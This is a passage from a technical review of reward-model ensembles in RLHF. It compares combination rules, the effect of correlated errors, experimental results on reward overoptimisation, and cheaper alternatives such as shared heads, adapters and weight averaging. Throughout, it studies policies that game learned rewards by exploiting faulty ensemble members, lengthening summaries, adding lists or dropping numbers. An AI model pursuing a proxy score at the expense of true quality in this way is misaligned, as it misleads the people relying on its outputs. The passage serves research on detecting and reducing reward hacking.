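An example shows how they differ. Five members score response A 2.0, 1.8, 2.2, 1.9 and 2.1, and response B 1.5, 1.6, 1.4, 1.5 and 5.5. The first four members prefer A, while the fifth prefers B by a wide margin. The last two columns give the results after subtracting 10 from both of the fifth member's scores, which leaves its preference unchanged.

| Rule | A | B | A, fifth member shifted | B, fifth member shifted |
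|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Median | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.90 | 1.50 |
| Minimum | 1.80 | 1.40 | −7.90 | −4.50 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 1.99 | 1.02 | −7.81 | −2.58 |
| Mean − standard deviation | 1.86 | 0.70 | −3.95 | −2.10 |

With centred scores, B wins only when the scores are combined by their mean. Averaging partly cancels ordinary errors that members don't share, but one large enough error can still decide the result. Here, a score only slightly above 4.0 from the fifth member would have been enough for B to win. A policy trained against the mean can therefore raise its score by exploiting a single faulty member.

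The median guards against extreme scores from a minority of members. With five members, two can be wrong by any amount, in either direction, and the median will still lie within the range of the other three. But if four members score the only correct response too low, the median will also be too low, even if the fifth member scores it accurately.

The minimum overestimates a response only if every member does, and it has no weight to tune. However, a single member that scores a good response too low makes the combined score too low. The minimum is also noisier than the mean. If five members have independent Gaussian errors with a variance of 1, the mean has an error variance of 0.20, the median 0.29 and the minimum 0.45.

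Subtracting λ times the variance from the mean score penalizes responses on which the members disagree. Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.5 in their main experiments. If all five members had scored B 1.5, its combined score would have been 1.50. Raising the fifth member's score to 5.5 lowers the combined score to 1.02. In general, raising one member's score increases the combined score only until that member is 1/(2λ) points above the mean, which is 1 point for λ = 0.5. Beyond that, exploiting that member further lowers the policy's reward. The penalty also applies to a response that four members rate highly and one rates poorly, regardless of which rating is right.

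The standard deviation is in the same units as the score, so doubling every score doubles a standard deviation penalty but quadruples a variance penalty. This makes a weight on the standard deviation easier to reuse with another set of preference models. *RewardUQ* treats the mean minus β standard deviations as the lower end of a confidence interval, and *OneTrans-GSR* uses the same expression to score its recommendations. The standard deviation penalizes large disagreements less heavily than the variance does, which matters mainly when one member's score is far from the others.

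In the shifted columns, the minimum picks B because the fifth member's scores are now the lowest for both responses, so the minimum is always that member's score. Both disagreement penalties also switch to B. The fifth member now scores far below the others, and its overestimate of B brings it closer to them, which makes the penalty for B smaller. The median still picks A after this shift, but other shifts would change that. Adding 10 to two of the first four members' scores and subtracting 10 from the other two would leave the fifth member in the middle for both responses, and the median would pick B by 5.5 to 2.1.

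All the rules except the mean are based on the assumption that an unusually high score is probably an error. This is reasonable in best-of-n sampling, because the preference model probably overestimates the response that scores highest out of many. But the assumption can be wrong, and experimental results differ on how often the cautious rules beat the mean.

### Correlated errors

The benefit of averaging depends on how far the members' errors move together from one response to the next. Suppose each member's error has variance σ² across responses, and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ. The variance of the sum of K errors consists of K variances of σ² and K(K − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by K² gives the error variance of the average:

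σ²·[ ρ + (1 − ρ)/K ].

This is the earlier formula for shared and private errors, with ρσ² in place of s² and (1 − ρ)σ² in place of v. With σ² = 1, the error variance of a five-member average is 0.36 if ρ is 0.2 and 0.84 if ρ is 0.8. With a hundred members, it is 0.21 and 0.80 respectively. Adding members can't reduce the variance below ρ, and at ρ = 0.8 five members already bring it close to that limit.

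This can also be expressed as the number of independent members that would do equally well, K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ). Five members are worth 2.8 independent ones at ρ = 0.2 and 1.2 at ρ = 0.8. Afrin and Shihab estimated this number for a panel of four learned judges and found about 1.5, which implies a correlation of around 0.56. They didn't know the true quality of the responses, so they measured errors relative to another preference model. If that model's errors are independent of the panel's, they look like an error shared by the whole panel, and the true number is higher than 1.5. If the model shares some of the panel's biases, those biases aren't counted as errors, and the estimate may be too high.

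The formula also shows why one different member can reduce error more than many similar ones. Suppose an ensemble has five equally accurate members with pairwise ρ = 0.8. Replacing one with an equally accurate member whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 with the others' lowers the average correlation to 0.56 and the error variance from 0.84 to 0.65. Adding more members of the original kind could never bring the variance below 0.80. But a plain average may get worse if the replacement is much less accurate than the rest.

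Best-of-n sampling carries the remaining error into the choice of response. Afrin and Shihab prove that if the average's errors have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance v, and its scores for the prompt have no constant offset, the winner of n candidates has an expected overestimate of at most

√( 2v·log n ).

On average, the selected candidate's true quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice the limit on the overestimate. For 16 candidates and a single preference model with error variance v = 1, that limit is 2.35 points. An ensemble of five members lowers it to 1.41 if the correlation between their errors is ρ = 0.2, but only to 2.16 if ρ = 0.8. Typical results are better than these limits. In simulations with Gaussian errors, the average overestimate never exceeded 56% of its limit, and the average loss of quality never exceeded 12% of its limit.

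*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment (2026)* also offers a proof that ensembling helps. It first shows that if a preference model's scores are close enough to the gold scores on the starting policy's responses, the gains from optimising against that model carry over to the gold score. It then derives how fast the average of preference models from different training runs converges, though the limit still contains the error those models share.

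A variance penalty doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a third response, C, should score 1.5, 1.6, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.5, but has a feature for which every member wrongly adds 2 points. The mean rises from 1.5 to 3.5, but the variance doesn't change because every score rises by the same amount. C's lowest score is now 3.4, and C beats A under all five rules.

Disagreement can even fall as the danger grows. On centred scores, the expected variance between members is

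σ²·(1 − ρ)·(K − 1)/K.

For five members with σ² = 1, this disagreement is 0.64 at ρ = 0.2 and 0.16 at ρ = 0.8. The error variance of the average is 0.36 and 0.84 respectively, and the two quantities sum to 1 in both cases. So when members of a given accuracy disagree less, more of their error remains after averaging.

Using different backbones reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), researchers trained a policy on school mathematics problems using the average verdict of four language models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, one of which was the policy itself. Accuracy improved at first, but with further training it fell while the average verdict kept rising.

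## What experiments found about ensembles

Every cautious combination rule relies on the members disagreeing more about the responses they misjudge. Experiments have tested this by comparing the members' disagreement with their errors, and by optimising a policy against an ensemble to see whether the policy's true quality falls.

### Does disagreement reveal errors?

Gleave and Irving compared the two directly in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* and found only a weak connection. They trained ensembles on TL;DR, a dataset of people's comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. All members of an ensemble started from the same backbone, which had 117 million, 417 million or 1.3 billion parameters.

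Gleave and Irving first used disagreement between ensemble members to choose training data. Human labels are expensive, so it would help to label only the comparisons that improve the model most. For each label, they drew 16 comparisons at random and chose the one on which the members' predicted probabilities varied most. After 4,096 labels, the ensemble was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons. Choosing the comparison with a predicted probability closest to 50% didn't help either. Christiano and colleagues had used a similar method for games and simulated robots, and by Gleave and Irving's count it had helped in about three-quarters of those tasks.

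Choosing data by disagreement could fail for other reasons, for example if all the comparisons were about equally informative, so the researchers ran a second test in which they knew the right answers. They trained one preference model on all the human labels and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then drew new labels from those probabilities, trained ensembles on part of the data, and compared the members' disagreement on each pair with the actual error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error. Training the members on different subsets of the data made no significant difference.

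Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all came from one backbone. They also suggest, by extrapolation, that an ensemble of thousands might be good enough, which seems optimistic. With Gaussian scores, a variance estimated from three members is typically off by about 100%, and one estimated from 42 members by about 22%, so using 42 members already removed most of the noise in measuring disagreement. The remaining problem was probably error shared by all the members, which disagreement can't detect in an ensemble of any size.

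These results come from a single task, and the researchers didn't train a policy. A weak signal could still be useful in optimisation, because a policy that exploits one faulty member produces responses that this member scores very differently from the rest.

### Ensembles tested against a gold model

Coste and colleagues tested this in 2023, using the gold-model design. Their gold model was a public preference model with 7 billion parameters, and their policy had 1.4 billion. The gold model labelled a pair of responses to each of 46,000 prompts. In one version of the data, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators. Each ensemble had five members that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. In the main experiments, each member had 44 million parameters.

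The researchers ran best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats, which took roughly 700 GPU hours for 1,000 prompts. They compared each ensemble with the average result of its members used individually. Ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with correct labels and up to about 75% when some labels were flipped. Taking the minimum score, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean, kept the gold score from declining over this range. With the plain mean and some labels flipped, the gold score rose and then fell.

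The percentages make the gains look larger than they are, because a percentage change in a gold score depends on where the scale's zero is. Win rates avoid this problem. In the noisy experiment, the response chosen with the variance penalty had a higher gold score than a single model's choice on 58.2% of prompts. The figure was 58.3% for the minimum and 57.8% for the mean. So the mean did overoptimise, but even at n = 12,500 it did almost as well as the variance penalty and the minimum. Members with 1.3 billion parameters gave higher win rates, and the difference between the variance penalty (73.8%) and the mean (72.3%) was again small.

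The choice of rule mattered more under reinforcement learning with PPO than under best-of-n sampling. With noisy labels and the largest members, the variance penalty won 63.1% of comparisons against single models, and the mean won 56.2%. With members of 7 million parameters, the figures were 59.0% and 50.8%, so averaging barely helped. A policy trained by reinforcement learning can keep shifting towards responses that a faulty member scores too highly, while best-of-n sampling can only choose among responses that the original policy already produces.

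Coste and colleagues also measured how the members' disagreement changed during PPO. With noisy labels, training against the mean increased the variance between members by a factor of about 2.5, but a variance penalty held the increase to about 20%. This is good evidence that the penalty keeps the policy away from responses that only some members overrate, as intended.

Without a KL penalty, using the ensemble's minimum or penalising its variance reduced overoptimisation in PPO but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it. A single model needs a penalty of 0.2, which lowers the policy's quality, and the smaller penalty avoided that loss. In a longer run of 10,000 steps instead of 3,000, the policies trained with ensembles and the small penalty stayed close to their best gold score.

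Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but a fifth member usually added little. The weight on the variance penalty didn't need careful tuning. Larger members and more training data improved results, and ensembles outperformed single models at every size. Coste and colleagues conclude that developers can combine an ensemble with a larger backbone and get the benefit of both.

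Among the five individual models trained on correct labels, the one with the worst validation loss did not overoptimise in best-of-n sampling, while others with better losses did. A developer choosing a single model by its held-out performance could easily have picked one that overoptimised. This is a good case for ensembles in general, since they remove the need to choose a single model.

The benefit seems to depend heavily on label noise. Coste and colleagues found it hard to produce overoptimisation with best-of-n unless they flipped some labels. *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) describes a low-compute repetition of their work, using ensembles of ten small models that take a language model's internal vectors as input. Ensembling again improved the results substantially, but the gain shrank when fewer than 5% of the labels were wrong. Random label errors don't consistently favour any feature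 of a response, so different training runs are likely to fit them somewhat differently, and an ensemble can reduce errors that differ between its members.

The published sample answers also show that a better gold score doesn't guarantee a correct answer. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained against a single model kept repeating that Seattle–Tacoma was a major hub. Policies trained with the cautious rules gave shorter and more varied answers, but one put the airport 43 miles away and another 70 miles east of the city. The airport is about 14 miles south of downtown, so the repetitive answer, which gave 10 miles, was closer than either. A policy this small will get many facts wrong whatever the training method.

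### Ensembles trained on human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues studied the same question in 2023 with labels from people. Two of their tasks, summarising Reddit posts (using the TL;DR comparisons) and continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant, used preference data. In the third, writing factually accurate summaries of news articles, the models learned instead from labels for whether one text supports another.

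For each task and model size, the experiments used two kinds of five-member ensemble built from the 25 models described earlier. Members of a fine-tuning ensemble share a backbone, while each member of a pretraining ensemble has its own.

The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons but often chose different responses in best-of-n sampling. Every 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the researchers sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy and checked how similarly pairs of preference models ranked them. Agreement fell during training, especially when the KL penalty was weak, and it was lower between models with different backbones. The comparisons in the dataset did not determine how to score the kinds of summary that the policy learned to write.

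The researchers measured quality with a larger preference model, T5-XXL, trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble members. The win rate is how often T5-XXL scored the chosen response above an ordinary response from the starting policy. With 3-billion-parameter members, averaged scores and 64 summaries to choose from, the win rate was 90.0% for the pretraining ensemble, 87.3% for the fine-tuning ensemble and 85.3% for a single model. The pretraining ensemble's choices lost about a third less often than the single model's. For the assistant task, with 32 responses to choose from, the win rates were 81.6%, 80.5% and 77.9%, in the same order.

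The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean helped slightly with the smallest members on TL;DR, raising the pretraining ensemble's win rate from 72.1% to 73.1%.

Under reinforcement learning, the type of ensemble mattered more. The table shows T5-XXL's average score for policies trained to summarise Reddit posts. The preference models had 770 million parameters, and each ensemble used the mean of its members' scores.

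| KL penalty | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |

Weakening the penalty from 0.10 to 0.03 improved all three policies. Weakening it further made the policies trained against the single model and the fine-tuning ensemble worse, even though their scores on the reward they were trained on kept rising. Only the policy trained against the pretraining ensemble benefited from the further weakening, but when the ensemble's members had 220 million parameters, this policy also got worse at the weakest penalty.

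T5-XXL may have scored responses too highly, because it was trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble members and could have picked up the same shortcuts. The researchers therefore also had PaLM 2 Large, a general language model that had not been trained on the comparisons, choose the better of two responses. It judged each pair eight times in each order, and the researchers used the majority verdict. To save compute, they did this only for the largest preference models.

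Ensembles also beat single models when PaLM 2 was the evaluator. In best-of-n sampling, the pretraining ensemble was significantly better than the fine-tuning ensemble on TL;DR, but not on the assistant task. In reinforcement learning, PaLM 2's evaluations showed more overoptimisation than T5-XXL's, with win rates falling as policies moved further from their starting point. Evaluating with a larger preference model trained on the same data, as T5-XXL was, can therefore miss some of the overoptimisation. On the factuality task, both kinds of ensemble brought only small gains in T5-XXL's evaluations.

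### Errors that no ensemble caught

To see what was going wrong, Eisenstein and colleagues compared the policies' outputs with the responses in the preference data. They identified five ways in which the outputs had changed dramatically during training, even though the reward came from a pretraining ensemble:

- The assistant wrote far more lists. About 8% of responses in the preference data contained one, whether people had preferred or rejected the response. After training, about 50% of the assistant's answers did.
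- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- The longest sequence of text that these summaries had in common with the original post also doubled.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became much shorter.
- They also left out more of the numbers in the article.

Most of these changes have an obvious source in the training signal. People slightly preferred longer summaries and those that copied more. A short summary without numbers makes fewer claims that could be false. The lists are harder to explain, since they were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. All five backbones had the same architecture and were trained on the same text, so the preference for lists might come from what they share, but the study doesn't establish this.

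The researchers attribute this to the members extrapolating alike. An ensemble can estimate uncertainty reasonably well for responses similar to its training data, especially when the choice between two responses is close. But optimisation moves the policy towards responses unlike the training data, where every member may continue the same trend.

A simple linear example shows why the combination rules don't stop this. Let L be the excess length of a response, with L = 1 as the largest excess in the training data. Five members score length as w·L, with weights w of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. As L grows, the combined scores are:

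- mean: L
- minimum: 0.8·L
- mean minus standard deviation: 0.86·L
- mean minus 0.5 × variance: L − 0.01·L²

The first three keep rising as responses get longer, so a policy can always gain by writing more. The variance penalty eventually outweighs the gain from length, but only at L = 50, fifty times the largest excess in the data. The members disagree more as responses get longer, but their average score also rises, at first much faster than the penalty. The minimum would stop rewarding length only if at least one member gave length a weight of zero or less.

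More data of the same kind could make this worse. If tens of thousands of comparisons contain a slight preference for longer summaries, they determine the weight on length quite precisely, so all ensemble members will learn nearly the same weight. The comparisons still provide no evidence about summaries longer than any in the dataset. Real preference models are not linear, so their scores need not keep rising with length, but they can have the same problem over the range that a policy reaches.

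The result for lists is less clear than the others. The share of answers with lists rose to about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members, which suggests that the other two members rewarded lists less. The researchers tracked lists only for the ensemble that used the mean score. A rule that gives more weight to the lowest scores might have produced fewer lists, but it could also have lowered the scores of answers where a list was useful.

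### Why the two studies reach different verdicts

Coste and colleagues report that cautious ensembles practically eliminate overoptimisation, at least with a small KL penalty in PPO. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles reduce overoptimisation but don't eliminate it. Both found that ensembles do better than single models on average.

Diversity can't explain the difference between the two studies' results. The study with the more optimistic results should, if anything, have left more errors uncorrected, because its ensembles varied only in fine-tuning seed, which the other study found to be the weaker source of diversity.

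The labels are a more likely explanation. Coste and colleagues took theirs from the gold model and added random errors. Human preferences also contain systematic tendencies, such as the slight liking for longer summaries, and every member of an ensemble can learn these. An ensemble is much better suited to handling random errors.

The choice of judge adds to this. In the gold-model experiment, the same model supplied the training labels and the final evaluation, so any bias the ensemble members learned from it would have counted as quality. Evaluation with PaLM 2, which had no such connection to the training data, showed more overoptimisation than evaluation with the judge that did. Both evaluations come from the same study, so this comparison is stronger evidence than one between the two studies.

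The studies also differed in how much they optimised. Coste and colleagues selected from up to 12,500 responses, while Eisenstein and colleagues stopped at 64, or about 3.2 nats. Extreme overestimates by a single ensemble member are easier to find among thousands of responses, which may be why the plain mean failed in the first study and was usually the best rule in the second. In reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues optimised more, training for 20,000 steps at each strength of the KL penalty, roughly until the policy stopped changing. They point out that a policy measured partway through training may not yet have found the highest-scoring responses available at its distance from the starting policy, so its curve can understate how exploitable the reward model is.

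A developer's situation is usually closer to the second study. The labels come from people or from language models with tendencies of their own.

### Tests on current models

The policies in both studies were small by today's standards, and equivalent experiments on recent models are hard to find. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy and an ensemble of three preference models, each with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 backbone and trained on a different resample of a general preference dataset. They used the ensemble's average score as the reward and measured the policy's true performance by the share of school mathematics problems it answered correctly.

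The researchers mainly asked whether a policy is safer to optimise if its earlier training kept it close to its original behaviour. They prepared three versions of the policy with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate preference model. They set β, the coefficient that controls how strongly DPO discourages change, to 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38, then trained each version against the ensemble. Their measure of damage, which adds up the moments when the ensemble's score had improved more than accuracy, was 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 respectively. The average standard deviation between members also rose, from 1.80 to 2.03 and 2.09. The researchers conclude that a more conservative start leads to more overoptimisation, because the policy exploits responses on which the members disagree.

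The evidence for this is weak. Three results fall into a predicted order by chance one time in six, so the paper's perfect rank correlation can't be significant at the reported 5% level. The researchers also made the KL penalty during reinforcement learning proportional to β, so the three runs differed in more than their starting policy.

The measure of damage also has a problem, because it divides both the ensemble score and the accuracy by their values at the start of training. In the run with the lowest β, the difference between the two ratios reached about minus 3 million, which would happen if the policy got no answers right in the first batch. The formula would then divide by a constant of about 10⁻⁷, turning a later accuracy of 36% into 3 million. The difference was also negative for most of the training, which by the paper's definition means that accuracy had improved more than the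 ensemble score, relative to the start.

The evidence for the proposed mechanism is also weak. A central proposition states that a higher β never makes the policy's responses more varied, but its proof concludes that a higher β never makes them less varied. In the experiment, the variety was nearly the same for all three versions. Sahoo and colleagues didn't train a policy against a single preference model or try a cautious rule, so their results can't show whether the ensemble helped.

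Other recent work measures accuracy without optimising a policy. *BaseReward* (2025), a study of preference models for images and text, reports substantial gains on benchmarks from combining several models. Adding a text-only model with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 backbone raised the ensemble's average on text benchmarks from 80.7 to 82.7. The added model's training data differed from the others', so the gain is consistent with the earlier finding that diversity matters. But the addition also made the ensemble larger, and using the same compute to improve one member might have worked as well.

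*RewardUQ* compares several ways of estimating uncertainty, using backbones from 600 million to 32 billion parameters. Methods score higher for being confident about pairs they rank correctly and lower for being confident about pairs they rank wrongly. No method was best throughout, and the backbone's size and previous training mattered more than the choice of method. For example, methods that leave the backbone unchanged did much better when it had already been fine-tuned as a preference model on about 26 million pairs. Improvements became smaller as models grew, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence in the larger ones.

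### One larger model at the same cost

Most of these experiments compare an ensemble with one of its own members, although the ensemble takes several times as much compute to run. A developer with enough compute for five preference models could instead use one model about five times the size. By the formula for correlated errors, an ensemble of five has 16% less error variance than a single member if the average correlation between members' errors is 0.8, and 64% less if it is 0.2. The larger model would need the same reduction to match the ensemble.

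Coste and colleagues cite as an advantage of ensembles that they avoid pretraining a larger backbone. This applies only when no larger backbone is already available. Developers can now download backbones in a wide range of sizes, so what matters for them is the compute needed for fine-tuning and scoring.

Few experiments compare preference models at equal compute. Eisenstein and colleagues don't make this comparison, but their results allow an approximate one. An ensemble of five models with 770 million parameters each has 3.85 billion in total, about 28% more than their single model with 3 billion. In the table, T5-XXL is the judge, and the ensemble's score is the mean of its members' scores. For reinforcement learning, the table gives the best score across the KL penalties tested.

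| Test | Fine-tuning ensemble, 5 × 770 million | Pretraining ensemble, 5 × 770 million | Single model, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, best of 64, win rate | 81.4% | 85.0% | 85.3% |
| Assistant, best of 32, win rate | 77.6% | 79.2% | 77.9% |
| TL;DR, reinforcement learning, score | 1.66 | 2.04 | 1.73 |
| Assistant, reinforcement learning, score | 2.20 | 2.29 | 2.32 |

The single model did at least slightly better than the fine-tuning ensemble in all four tests, despite having fewer parameters. The pretraining ensemble did about as well as the single model overall and clearly better in one test, reinforcement learning on TL;DR. For most developers, though, the fine-tuning ensemble is the realistic alternative to a single model.

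At the next size down, the comparison favours the larger model more strongly. On TL;DR, five models with 220 million parameters each won 70.0% of the time as a fine-tuning ensemble and 72.1% as a pretraining ensemble, while a single model with 770 million parameters won 79.2%. On the assistant task, the win rates were 74.1%, 75.2% and 75.9%, in the same order. Some of these differences are too small to mean much, and T5-XXL may share errors with all the models it evaluated. The models are also old, and doubling the size of a modern backbone may bring a smaller improvement.

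Two studies of ordinary language models, which predict the next word, suggest that whether an ensemble beats a larger single model depends on scale. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) compares ensembles with single models that have the same total parameters or training compute. An ensemble removes the part of the loss that comes from differences between training runs, while a larger model improves the predictions themselves. The fitted trends imply that ensembling helps more beyond some scale, but most of the ensembles tested still had a higher loss than the larger single model.

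*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) uses a fixed dataset, which is closer to the situation of a developer with limited human comparisons. With a small compute budget, widening a single model lowered the loss more than adding ensemble members did. With a larger budget, ensembles did better than single models when the width of the single models was capped. When that cap was raised to sixteen times the original width and ensembles were limited to 32 members, the widest single model beat ensembles of the narrower models at large budgets.

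Neither study trained a policy against its models, so they can't show whether an ensemble of preference models is better than a larger model. An ensemble could have the same average error as a larger model and still be harder to exploit, because a response gets a high score only if several members score it too highly. The reinforcement learning result on TL;DR is consistent with this for separately pretrained members, but the same experiments give no sign of such an advantage over a larger model for members that share a backbone.

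## Cheaper substitutes for a full ensemble

An ensemble of five preference models takes about five times as much compute to run as one of its members, and a single larger model may make better use of that compute. The comparison changes if developers can get several scores, or an estimate of how uncertain one score is, with little more compute than one model needs. To do this, they can share weights between the members, merge the members after training, or calculate the uncertainty of a single model directly.

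### Several scoring heads on one backbone

Nearly all of the computation in scoring a response happens in the backbone. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, therefore put three scoring layers, or heads, on one backbone and trained them together. The backbone computes a response's internal vector once, each head turns that vector into a score, and the policy receives the lowest score as its reward.

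They tested this with a gold model of 6.7 billion parameters, a policy and preference models of 1.3 billion each, and a quarter of the preference labels flipped. When PPO used a single preference model, the gold score rose and then fell. A shared model with three heads prevented most of the fall, about as well as three separate models did. The separate models each needed three passes over the data, and failed to prevent overoptimisation after only one. The shared model needed one pass, so its training took one pass through a backbone compared with nine for the separate models.

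This is one small experiment, and it has no single-head model trained for the same one pass to show how much the extra heads contributed. Ahmed and colleagues also don't mention centring the heads' scores. Without centring, which head gives the minimum can depend on the heads' arbitrary zero points. They stopped at three heads because they read earlier work as finding no gain from a fourth member, but Coste and colleagues had found four noticeably better than three.

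Linear heads trained on the same data over a frozen backbone can differ only where the data don't determine their weights. The Bradley–Terry loss is convex in a linear head's weights, so every local minimum is a global one, and heads trained to the minimum reach the same weights wherever the data determine them, whatever their seeds. Each comparison moves a head's weights along the difference between the two responses' internal vectors. In a direction in which no pair differs, every head keeps its random starting weight.

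*RewardUQ* includes an ensemble of small neural-network heads on a frozen backbone, with a penalty that preserves some of this variety by pulling each head towards its own starting weights. Suppose that along one direction the loss is ½h(w − w*)² and the penalty for head i is ½λ(w − a_i)², where a_i is that head's starting weight. The sum is smallest at

w = (h·w* + λ·a_i) / (h + λ).

Training therefore shrinks the spread between heads to λ/(h + λ) of its original size. If the data contain no information about the direction, h is zero and the whole spread remains. If h is 99 times λ, 1% remains. The heads' scores will therefore differ on a response with an unfamiliar kind of feature, but hardly at all on one with far more than usual of a familiar feature, such as length, because the data fix the weight on length almost exactly.

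The argument is less rigorous when the backbone trains along with the heads, as in the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, because the loss is then no longer convex. But every head still receives the same internal vector, so if the backbone represents an invented citation the same way as a real one, no head can score them differently.

### Low-rank adapters

Adapters let each member change the backbone slightly. The original weights stay fixed, and for a large weight matrix W the member learns a correction BA and uses W + BA instead. A 2,048 × 2,048 matrix W has about 4.2 million weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they have 32,768 weights, less than 1% as many. Zhai and colleagues built ensembles of preference models this way in 2023 and penalised the policy for uncertain scores.

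Using a separate adapter for each member on a shared backbone saves memory and storage but little scoring time. Each adapter changes the internal vectors from the first adapted layer onwards, so the backbone has to process every response once per member. *RewardUQ* tests adapters only on backbones of up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute they need, but it tests methods that need less compute on backbones of up to 32 billion.

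Adapters can let ensemble members extract different information from the text, which heads on a shared backbone can't do. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) cites a 2024 comparison by Zhang and colleagues in which ensembles of adapters resisted overoptimisation better than ensembles of linear heads. All the members still inherit the same pretrained weights, including any biases learned in pretraining.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

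Developers can also train the ensemble members separately and then average their weights into one model. Ramé and colleagues proposed this for preference models in 2024 and called it WARM (weight-averaged reward models). Training takes as much compute as for a full ensemble, but scoring takes no more than for a single model.

A toy network shows how the result differs from averaging scores. Suppose that a hidden unit detects some pattern in a response, with an incoming weight a and an outgoing weight b, so that it adds a·b to the score whenever the pattern is present. A model that has learned the pattern has a = b = 1, and one that hasn't has a = b = 0. With three models, the pattern adds the following amounts:

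| What the three models learned | Average of the three scores | Score of the averaged model |
|---|---|---|
| All learned the pattern, in the same unit | 1 | 1 |
| Only one learned the pattern | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| All learned the pattern, each in a different unit | 1 | 0.33 |

If only one of three runs memorised a quirk of the data, averaging their scores leaves a third of its effect, while averaging their weights leaves a ninth. This gives a reason to expect the weight-averaged model to discard memorised patterns. But averaging the weights also destroys most of a useful pattern if the models store it in different units.

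Weight averaging requires members fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, so that their hidden units start out aligned. A network computes the same function if two of its hidden units swap places, so models trained from different random weights can store the same pattern in different units. This rules out averaging the weights of a Llama model and a Gemma model, or of separately pretrained copies of one design. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning gave smaller gains than ensembles of separately pretrained members.

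The toy network probably exaggerates the benefit. Fine-tuning often changes the weights only slightly, and for small changes the score is nearly a linear function of the weights, so averaging the members' weights gives almost the same result as averaging their scores. Members trained on the same comparisons may also memorise the same pairs in similar ways, and averaging doesn't weaken a shortcut that every run stores in the same unit. The averaged model also returns only one score, so it doesn't show how much the members disagree.

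### Merging experts within one model

Fu and Xue duplicate parts of a single model instead of training several complete ones. Language models usually alternate between attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text, and feed-forward layers, which process each word or word piece separately. Fu and Xue make eight copies, called experts, of each feed-forward layer they expand, and the experts share the rest of the model's weights. One expert is always active and supplies 75% of the layer's output. For each word or word piece, a router picks two, four or six of the other seven, which supply the remaining 25%.

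After training on preference data, the eight experts are merged by weighted average into one feed-forward layer of the original size. The always-active expert gets a weight of 0.75, and the other seven share the remaining 0.25 in proportions learned from 1,000 of the training comparisons. All eight start as identical copies because averaging needs a common starting point.

The learned proportions can hardly matter, because they start equal and change for at most 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001. If the optimiser was Adam, as in the paper's other training, each underlying parameter can move by about 0.02 in total. The largest proportion would then be at most about 4% larger than the smallest, so the method practically takes a plain average of the seven.

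Fu and Xue measured the costs with TinyLlama, a backbone of 1.1 billion parameters. The scoring times are for batches of 32 responses.

| Method | Training time | Scoring time per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | about 1 hour | 382 ms |
| Eight experts, not merged | about 1.5 hours | 914 ms |
| Four separate models | about 4 hours | 1,544 ms |
| Eight experts, merged | about 2 hours | 382 ms |

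They then trained policies with PPO and scored them with a 13-billion-parameter gold model. For policies trained against the single preference model, the gold score rose early and then collapsed. With the merged model, it also declined after its peak but ended much higher. When four or six experts were active during training, the merged model generally led to higher gold scores than an ensemble of four separate models, whether the ensemble used the mean, the minimum or a variance penalty. It also generally did better than their version of WARM, which averaged three models trained with different learning rates.

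The gold model was trained on the same human comparisons as the models under test, so it may share their shortcuts. Fu and Xue also had GPT-4.1 nano compare the policies' answers, and the results were less clear. The merged model with six active experts won 22.0% of comparisons against the ensemble's mean and lost 17.6%, with the rest tied. The version with four active experts won 11.8% and lost 17.1%. On this evidence, the merged model is about as good as a small ensemble and needs a quarter of the computation for scoring.

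The single-model baseline ranked only 44.6% of held-out helpfulness comparisons correctly, which is worse than guessing. The ensembles reached about 55% and the best merged model 57.6%. Averaging models that are each below chance would not normally raise accuracy above chance, so the ensembles may differ from the baseline in more than the number of models.

It is also unclear whether merging makes the preference model harder to exploit. With six active experts, the gold score reached a higher peak under the merged model but then fell, while under the unmerged experts it generally kept rising. The results also depended on the share of the always-active expert. The gold score at the end of training was higher with a share of 50% than with 75%, and with 10% it declined while the preference model's own score kept rising. A developer without a gold model would have trouble choosing this share.

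### The Bayesian linear head

The Bayesian linear head can be used to detect unreliable scores, which a merged model's score alone does not reveal. It calculates how well the preference data determine the weights of the scoring layer. Let z be a response's internal vector and w be those weights, so that the score is wᵀz. Ordinary training with a squared penalty finds only the most probable weights under a Gaussian prior with standard deviation τ. The Bayesian head also keeps the spread of plausible weights around them, which it approximates with another Gaussian.

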